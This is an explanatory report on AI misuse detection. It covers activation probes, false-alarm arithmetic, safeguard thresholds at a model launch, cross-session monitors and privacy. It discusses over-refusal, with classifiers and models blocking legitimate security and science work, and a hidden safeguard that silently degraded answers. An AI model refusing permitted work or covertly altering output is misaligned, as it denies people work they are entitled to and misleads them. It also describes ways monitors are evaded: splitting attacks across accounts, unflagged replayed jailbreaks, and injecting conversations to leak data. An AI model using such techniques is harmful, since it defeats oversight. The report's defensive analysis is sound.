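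The 0.56% is also much lower than the 5.44% false-positive rate in the main test, whose harmless sessions were deliberately challenging, while most coding has little to do with attacks. Within the main test, the probe flagged 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data and 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions. The false-positive rate therefore depends on what a provider's users do as well as on the probe.

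### Replayed attacks and serving cost

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks that had already got past Beam's other safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company, had run an automated red-teaming agent against Beam with 88 harmful goals. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. When Reflection AI replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it, leaving 87 unflagged (0.56% of all attempts).

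A reduction of more than 90% is impressive, especially as most of the flags came early enough to prevent any answer. But the attacker had never faced the probe and couldn't learn from its flags. For 16 of the 88 goals, at least one successful attack went unflagged, and a persistent attacker could look for such gaps.

The probe needs little computation, but running it alongside Beam still takes time and hardware. Reflection AI served Beam on four graphics processors to as many as 64 users at once and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users, running the probe on one of the four processors reduced output by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

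Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure that Reflection AI emphasises. But the fifth processor increases the hardware by a quarter, so output per processor falls by about 20%. Sharing a processor is therefore better value in this setup unless the provider needs the speed. Even with a fifth processor, the probe is far cheaper than having a second large model read every chunk.

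### One model, one policy

A probe's weights are useful only for the model it was trained on. Another model can represent the same sentence with different numbers, even if it has the same number of activations. A provider that releases a new model therefore has to collect new activations and retrain the probe.

The labelled text can be reused, which makes retraining easier. Some of Reflection AI's training sessions came from other models, and the researchers ran the recorded text through Beam to get its activations. Training on other models' sessions lowered the score slightly. When tested on sessions that Beam had generated, a probe trained on sessions from a DeepSeek model scored 0.897, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own.

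The Iris Cyber Probe's policy is also fixed, so unlike a prompted text monitor, the probe needs retraining when the rules change. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) examines a possible compromise that combines a written prompt with a probe. The paper recommends this approach when enough computation is available, because the combination needs less training data and works well on new kinds of examples. Alfano and colleagues also hope to build probes that users can direct with a prompt.

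Mistakes in the labels can pass into the probe. Anthropic trained its linear probe on scores from a text classifier, and Reflection AI used labels from its multi-question procedure. The Iris Cyber Probe did better than a text monitor that judges each chunk once, but a probe can do this without being better than the procedure that produced its labels. If that procedure consistently labels legitimate security testing as an attack, training the probe on more of those labels will reproduce the error.

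Running a probe also requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses a closed model through its provider receives only text, so it can add its own text classifier but not its own probe. Outside researchers who want to check a provider's claims have the same problem. Open-weight models give outsiders access to activations, but anyone who runs such a model can also run it without the probe.

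Access to activations doesn't give a provider information that the model never received. If an honest user and a fraudster send identical conversations, the model computes the same activations for both, so the probe gives them the same score.

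## False alarms, missed cases and the rarity of misuse

When misuse is rare, even a detector that seldom flags harmless sessions can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a session, but then it misses more misuse. The choice of threshold can be contentious, as it was when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

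### A million sessions

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, 100 of which are misuse. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A second detector then checks only the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. These figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Misuse flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
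| After the second detector | 81 | about 50 | 62% |

About 98% of the first detector's flags are wrong, even though it catches 90% of misuse and flags only 0.5% of harmless sessions. With 999,900 harmless sessions and 100 cases of misuse, those rates produce about 5,000 false alarms and 90 correct flags. The second detector removes nearly all of the false alarms, but the two together miss 19 of the 100 cases.

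The calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before any detector runs, the odds that a session is misuse are about 1 to 10,000. A flag changes them as follows:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

The first flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.005, or 180, which brings them to about 1 to 56. The second multiplies them by 0.9/0.01, or 90, which brings them to about 1.6 to 1.

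When misuse is rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision much more than raising recall. If the first detector caught all 100 cases, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving its false-positive rate would nearly double its precision, to 3.5%. It would have to flag only about one harmless session in 11,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

Outsiders can sometimes calculate a detector's maximum possible precision without knowing its recall. Correct flags can't outnumber cases of misuse, so precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of traffic flagged. Anthropic's probe-based system for weapons flagged 0.05% of queries in its month-long trial. If one query in 10,000 had been a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at most a fifth of the flags could have been correct. The real base rate may be much lower, which would make the maximum precision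 lower too.

### Why a second check helps less than expected

The jump from 1.8% to 62% depends on the second detector dismissing 99% of the first one's false alarms. That would be hard in practice, because many of those false alarms come from people whose work resembles an attack, such as security testers, and the same resemblance will often trigger the second detector too. The problem is worse if the provider trained both detectors on the same labels.

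Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 false alarms come from legitimate security work and the other 4,000 are random errors. The second detector still flags only 1% of the random errors, but half of the security work. It now passes on 540 false alarms along with the 81 correct flags, so precision is 13% instead of 62%.

Related errors can also help a little. If both detectors detect the same obvious attacks, the second will confirm nearly all of the 90 correct flags instead of losing nine. But it can't recover the ten cases that the first detector missed, which are likely to look the most ordinary.

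A second check adds more when it uses different evidence. For example, Anthropic gained more from pairing a probe with a text classifier than from pairing two text classifiers. OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. A convincing lie can get past the refusals and the classifiers, but a later investigation may expose it. A human reviewer who only rereads the conversation may repeat the classifier's mistake, but confirming a testing contract would give the reviewer new evidence.

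### Choosing a threshold

The next table shows three thresholds for a single detector in the same million sessions, again with illustrative figures. The last column shows how many more harmless sessions the detector flags for each additional case it catches, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | Recall | Misuse missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Extra false alarms per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
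| Lenient | 60% | 40 | 500 | |
| Middle | 90% | 10 | 5,000 | 150 |
| Strict | 99% | 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Each further case a detector catches brings more false alarms than the last, because it catches the obvious cases first. Interrupting 5,000 people to stop one more scam letter would be hard to justify, but interrupting that many to stop someone from making a biological weapon could be worth it.

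If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the provider can calculate the best threshold from the harm H of a missed case and the cost C of a false alarm. It should flag a session with probability p of being misuse when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

threshold = C / (C + H)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should flag every session with more than a 1% chance of being misuse. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in a million. In the example, one session in 10,000 is misuse, so the average session already exceeds that threshold. The provider might as well block the whole subject, which is close to what Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

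In practice H is largely a guess, and C depends on what the provider does after a flag. A slightly worse answer harms an honest user much less than a closed account does, so a provider can reasonably use a low threshold for degrading an answer and a high threshold for closing an account.

### Messages, sessions and users

Published error rates can be hard to compare because some are per message and others are per session or per user. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless messages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table uses an illustrative f of 0.1%.

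| What the provider counts | Harmless messages | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A single message | 1 | 0.1% |
| A short session | 20 | 2% |
| A long agent session | 500 | 39% |
| A heavy user's month | 2,000 | 86% |

The same detector could therefore have a false-positive rate of 0.1% or 86%, depending on what the provider counts. To keep the rate for the long session to 2%, the detector could flag only about 0.004% of harmless messages, and the stricter threshold would lower its recall. Averaging scores over neighbouring text, as the probes do, reduces the problem.

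Real errors aren't independent, so the table overstates most users' risk of a false alarm. In entirely harmless sessions, Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.8% of chunks. Sessions in its training data averaged about 20 chunks. If the test sessions were about as long and the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless sessions would have had a false alarm, but only 5.44% did. The false alarms probably clustered in a few sessions.

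When a detector's flags cluster on the same users, a few people bear most of the burden. Suppose a detector flags 5% of all sessions, and every flag falls on the same tenth of users. If everyone has the same number of sessions, those users lose half of theirs, and the other 90% of users are unaffected.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Recent tests with security questions show that wrongful refusals are still common. In *CyberDualEval*, for example, five of the closed models refused at least 28% of the safe requests. Those requests all concerned software vulnerabilities, so the rates are a poor guide to refusals in ordinary programming. They are more relevant to people who look for vulnerabilities professionally, because similar requests make up much of their work.

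Newer models don't always make fewer of these mistakes. Anthropic reports that, on security-related tests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A provider makes the same tradeoff when it lowers a detection threshold.

A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. The requests were difficult ones, drawn from real use and from people trying to defeat the safeguards. The comparison covers many kinds of harm, so it doesn't establish how much security professionals benefited.

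These tests also measure the model's own refusals. A separate classifier can block a request that the model would have answered, so a user may face more refusals than the model's score suggests.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into competing models. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies.

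Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately made them cautious. Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements.

The 5% is a flag rate, but if misuse is rare, it is almost the same as the false-positive rate. If one session in 10,000 were misuse and the safeguards triggered in 5%, at least 99.8% of the flagged sessions would be harmless. However, Anthropic meant to block much of that harmless work. Its later system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking an honest penetration tester isn't a false positive, because the company intends to block penetration testing.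 Anthropic's false positives could therefore fall without honest users being blocked less often overall.

Security researchers complained within days. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that Fable rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, which seemed to react to keywords. But he also thought it better to block too much at launch and relax the limits later, according to a Ukrainian-language report (Сизов, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, 2026).

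A few complaints can't establish an error rate, but outside tests also triggered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, at least three times the average share of sessions that Anthropic reported. The diverted tasks still got an answer, though probably a weaker one than Fable 5 would have given.

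The effect was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to have done that badly on the diverted questions, so the testers may have counted blocked questions as wrong. In that case, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. Most users rarely ask such questions, but for a working scientist this result may be a better guide than the 5% average.

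People can complain only about safeguards they notice. Fable 5 also launched with a hidden one, aimed at people using it to develop advanced AI models. Users could mistake its altered answers for ordinary model failures. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible after AI researchers protested. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to WinBuzzer (2026), which also points out that it mainly flagged people testing or building advanced AI. If 1% of users, with average usage, accounted for all of the affected traffic, the safeguard would have affected 3% of their requests.

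### Withdrawal and return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. Peter Swire, the former White House adviser, told Stokel-Walker that the government's real goal had been to block everyone, including Americans.

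In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. It said that less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results, and that the work involved was routine defence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in having the order lifted, but other researchers could check whether the competitors' models produce the same results. If they do, attackers lost very little from the withdrawal.

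About 100 security professionals published an open letter against the order on June 15. They included former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos. They said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, according to Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They mainly argued that adversaries would keep building their own tools in the meantime.

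The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

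The 99% measures recall for one known technique, so it doesn't show how much other misuse the classifier would catch. Anthropic also didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged. Routine coding is very common, so even a small increase in the rate of false alarms could affect a lot of people. The blocked behaviour was low-risk, according to Anthropic, so flagging more harmless requests to block it looks like a poor way to prevent harm. It makes more sense as a concession made to get the model back.

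### The case for starting strict

Anthropic's main argument for launching Fable 5 with strict safeguards was that they allowed an earlier release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Most users could work with Fable 5 in the meantime. When the classifiers blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, much as it would have if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.

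A stricter classifier can also limit the damage from a bypass. Anthropic describes blocking some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material inside this margin, and needs a more serious bypass to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and says that every bypass of the model reported by the end of June was of the minor kind.

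Starting with a strict classifier also has a practical advantage. Honest users complain when it blocks them, and the provider can learn from those complaints where to relax it. Attackers whom a classifier misses keep quiet, so a provider that starts with a lenient one may learn of its mistakes only after someone has suffered harm.

The open letter's argument that restrictions disarm defenders was about the government's complete withdrawal of both models. It applies less strongly to the classifiers, because defenders could still use Opus 4.8 and some had Mythos 5. But a defender without access to Mythos 5 needs the strongest model for the tasks that the classifiers block.

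The case for starting with strict limits seems stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A missed case in biology could be catastrophic, and a researcher who has to wait a few weeks for a better model usually loses only time. Security teams face attackers every day, and each delay leaves known flaws open for longer. In both fields, the argument also depends on the provider relaxing the limits once it has better classifiers.

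### After the return

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that relaxed its biology limits and, in its testing, cut diversions of biology-related requests to a weaker model by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. The update let Fable 5 help with everyday health questions, biology lessons and more clinical work. The model still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use.

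The 85% also gives an idea of how imprecise the original classifier was. If the new one still catches nearly everything Anthropic wants to block, at most about 15% of the earlier biology diversions were for such requests. The share that was real misuse must be lower still, because the blocked subjects include a lot of legitimate research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gave no recall figure, so some of the 85% could be misuse that the classifier now misses.

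Progress in cybersecurity has been less clear. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks. It still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. A wider margin could produce fewer false positives if the classifier has become more accurate, or if Anthropic now counts more of the blocked requests as ones it meant to block.

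Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards still send "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. The page gives no percentage to compare with the 5% from June. Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work suffers to apply for verified access. That could help security professionals more than a small change in the threshold would, because verifying their identity gives Anthropic evidence that is missing from their requests.

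## Context across sessions and accounts

A request that looks harmless by itself can look suspicious beside the same user's other requests. Providers therefore analyse many sessions together, which gives them evidence that no classifier or probe could find in a single conversation. This requires them to store and analyse the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Patterns and their innocent explanations

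| Pattern | Why it looks suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Separate requests produce parts that fit together, such as a login page and an email that links to it | A developer is building a real website |
| Shared target | Many requests concern one company's systems | The company hired the user to test them |
| Repetition | Hundreds of accounts ask for nearly the same text | People copied a popular prompt |
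| Linked accounts | Several accounts use the same payment card | Colleagues share a company card |
| Purpose that doesn't fit | A self-described security tester asks how large a ransom to demand | Hard to think of one |

Most of these patterns have plausible innocent explanations, so a provider usually needs several together as evidence of misuse. A stated purpose that doesn't fit the work is stronger evidence, because the user's own requests contradict it.

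Detecting misuse can depend heavily on combining evidence from different sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, that pursued about thirty victims through Claude Code. The attackers used separate software to divide the work into small tasks that looked defensive, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing the sessions together. The Iranian malware developer's small web-development tasks also hid their larger purpose, on a smaller scale.

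### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic publishes the sequence that its threat intelligence team follows:

1. The team gets a lead from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations or public sources.
2. Investigators review the activity to learn what the user was doing and how.
3. Where the evidence allows, they work out who the user is.
4. They ban the accounts involved.
5. They use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards.
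6. When relevant, they share the findings with governments, partners and the public.

A ban doesn't depend on the third step, since evidence that an account broke the rules is enough without knowing who runs it. Attribution has also become harder. Anthropic says investigators can no longer tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication, because one person with AI can now do what once seemed to require a well-funded team. They can still use other clues. In one espionage case, Anthropic relied on a Russian-speaking operator's methods and choice of targets, and noted that its conclusion agreed with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard.

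Training a detector on banned accounts makes it better at finding similar accounts, but may not help it find the kinds it missed. Leads from partners and public sources are valuable partly because they don't depend on the provider's detectors.

### Summaries of summaries

Staff can't read every session, and a single long agent session can fill most of the text a model can process at once. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic dealt with this when it let Claude operate a computer desktop:

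1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It cites representative interactions and assigns a level of harm.
3. A member of staff reads the concerning reports. If the report seems right, this person checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

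A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The two look the same in one interaction, but a report on several hundred interactions could show that the user was clicking on advertisements all day. The model is also instructed to report obvious harm that its instructions don't list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had thought to include.

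Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. If 4% are not accurate enough, a report based on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 unreliable summaries, so checking the original text is important.

These figures don't show how much misuse the system finds. Anthropic measured the precision and recall of the final harm levels but published neither. The measurements relied on the judgments of reviewers who had first read the model's report and may have been swayed by it. Apart from activity by known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour the system had found was a limited amount of advertising spam, so it had little serious misuse to detect.

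### Clustering with Clio

A report on one user can't show that hundreds of users are doing the same thing. Anthropic uses Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to look for this by grouping conversations from many accounts. A model first describes the topic of each conversation. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups conversations with similar numbers, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. An analyst can browse the groups without knowing in advance what to look for.

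The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This doesn't show how well Clio detects misuse, because a fraudster's conversations can have the same topic as a legitimate user's. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The real cases are better evidence of its value for finding misuse. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but investigators found that a network of automated accounts was producing spam. Another group led them to accounts that resold access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a simple text-matching search would have missed.

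Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. The researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Grouping similar errors shows the provider what to fix, even when a single error might look like chance.

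Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it is a poor tool for finding one person with an unusual and dangerous project. Innocent people can also end up in a suspicious group, and Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically on that basis. Clio is still in use under the name Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to study Claude conversations. When their results included categories of misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregate data to its Safeguards team.

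### Monitors with a memory

Summaries and clusters mostly help a provider investigate a campaign afterwards. To interrupt a campaign, a monitor has to consider earlier requests when it assesses a new one.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that tracks requests across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account and keeps the most suspicious examples in each group. If one request scores high, or a group accumulates several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest. The system added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

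The researchers tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks divided among separate accounts, which they hid in harmless coding and web sessions.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
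| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory clearly helped, although the researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused even one of its harmful requests. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, so the same false-positive rate would produce many more wrongful refusals for each campaign caught. The advantage of memory also narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

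During two months of red-teaming, the monitor also caught ordinary attempts to get around safeguards, because people reused variants of the same attempt after switching accounts. An earlier version caused false alarms by keeping ambiguous examples for too long, so the researchers changed how the system selects evidence.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system that records what the user of a single account has obtained across sessions. Experts first list the parts that each kind of attack requires. A model then checks the answers in each session for those parts, and the system adds any new ones to the user's inventory. If an attack requires four parts and the threshold for flagging is 75%, the system will flag a user who obtains three of them over three months, however many harmless sessions come in between.

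The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. All three used the same language model as judge.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Magnet's precision here is calculated from its recall and its published F1 score of 84.0%, which combines precision and recall. Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector is about five cases.

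The high precision also depends on how common attacks were in the test. Half the scenarios were harmful, so these figures imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if 100 out of a million users were attackers, it would catch 75 of them and flag about 36,000 honest users.

Magnet ignores users' stated purposes because users can lie. This means a cover story doesn't help an attacker much, but it also means legitimate users can't clear themselves by explaining their work. Over a year, a web developer might ask for a login form, an email template and hosting instructions, which the researchers list as an example of what a phishing attack might require. Because the inventory never shrinks, the developer's risk of a false alarm grows with every project. Magnet is therefore better suited to choosing which accounts to investigate than to deciding which ones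 to ban.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors on 26 attacks whose wording made them harder to recognise. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 14, and one that read the full log caught 13. A monitor with a small memory for the most unusual messages caught 19. The sample is small, but it suggests that selecting which messages to keep helps a monitor more than giving it the user's entire history.

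### The study of 832 banned accounts

Account histories also let a provider compare attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques. They then summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary, which produced 13,873 observations.

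The study found that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) had sought help developing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. Most of these users therefore wanted more help with preparing attacks than with running them. How the accounts were selected affects these percentages, because accounts that Anthropic banned after one or two requests probably left too little detail to include.

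### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic added the parts because it wanted to know which cases deserve attention, including those where one part is absent or unclear. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if any of the three is missing.

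The researchers explain the choice with two scenarios. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. In the other, someone with clear malicious intent develops working malware but has no known victim. The table scores each part out of 10 for illustration and includes a milder case for comparison.

| Case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
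|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental attack program | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| Malware with no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Moderate in every respect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 12 |

Multiplying the parts ranks the moderate case first and makes the other two look negligible, while adding the parts ranks both above the moderate case. But adding also gives the careless novice and the criminal the same total. A provider might only need to block the novice's program but would want to ban the criminal, so it has to look at the separate parts before deciding what to do. Anthropic says the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

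### Rising risk and the role of skill

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. Requests also shifted somewhat from building tools towards work inside victims' networks. For example, observations of automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while those of developing attack tools fell by 12%.

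This shift supports the view that attackers changed their behaviour, but Anthropic would have seen the same shift if it had got better at detecting work inside networks. Claude's progress could also have raised the scores, because the model's contribution is one of their three parts. Running the same detectors over both halves of the year would help separate better detection from a real change in behaviour.

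Technical skill was only weakly correlated with risk. The researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid correlating it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 with the remaining score. Differences in skill therefore accounted for only about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in that score. The number of techniques a user tried was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

The scoring method may explain part of this result. Skilled attackers may need less help, which would lower the model's contribution and offset the greater threat they pose. The weak correlation is therefore better evidence about who gets dangerous help from Claude than about who is dangerous in general.

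Anthropic's main evidence that coordinating AI matters more than skill is the espionage campaign from November 2025. The campaign received a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. ATT&CK has no categories for coordinating agents, so the study could not count this behaviour across all 832 accounts. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but it relies heavily on one case.

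### What account evidence misses

All of these methods work best when one account corresponds to one person, which is no longer the case when credentials are stolen. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account contained both the company's ordinary work and the criminals' requests. A sudden change in behaviour could reveal the theft, but only if the provider knows what is normal for that customer.

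A reseller's account can represent many people. A provider that reads their sessions together may see a pattern that no single customer created, or miss a fraudster among hundreds of harmless users. The studio behind the fake dating apps accessed Claude through a reseller.

Some business services don't keep prompts or answers after processing them, so the provider has no history to review. If an operation uses several companies' models, even a provider with complete records has records of only its own part. Isak and Dressman did not test attacks spread over several accounts or model families. They suggest that payment details or devices might link accounts more reliably than usernames, but those links wouldn't help one provider see another's records. Sharing findings between companies can help, although usually after at least one of them has recognised the misuse.

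### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal problems, and companies give them confidential documents. To look for misuse across sessions, a provider has to keep this material and let software, and sometimes staff, examine it. Nearly all of it comes from people under no suspicion.

Providers can also use stored conversations for purposes other than misuse detection. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Such projects help explain why users might doubt that a provider will use their conversations only for safety.

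Providers protect users' privacy partly by limiting what their staff can see. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards small groups of conversations and has a model remove any group whose summary contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off both protections and can link the results to individual accounts, because it could hardly ban a small network of accounts otherwise. Users' privacy then depends on rules that limit access to a few authorised staff.

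The research version has its own weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They added conversations designed to make the summaries expose another user's details. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and their answers were almost always right. The success rate fell when Clio processed more conversations.

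Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. In August 2026 it reported that an audit by Imperial College London had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider outsiders who add their own conversations. The objection is reasonable, because Anthropic had just given outside researchers access to the tool and published their results, which makes such an attack more attractive. The dispute matters less for misuse detection, where authorised staff can already link the results to accounts.

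The other reply is to limit how long providers keep data and who holds it. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It can keep them longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it. The company argues that it can't detect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts if it deletes each interaction immediately. Many businesses accepted the reasoning but found the rule hard to accommodate, especially those in regulated industries.

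In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It looks for risks across interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. The customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this protection from particular customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review content that classifiers have flagged.

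In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system designed with more than 100 businesses. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The company planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

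These systems largely address the objections to human reviewers and to storage by the provider, but the provider's software still has to analyse the conversations. Warning the customer is useful when a bank's credentials have been stolen, but if the customer is itself running a fraud, the warning would reveal that the fraud had been detected. Anthropic doesn't explain how its system would link the parts of a campaign spread across several customers who each hold their own data.

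Both systems are for businesses. People with personal accounts have to rely on the provider's internal rules.

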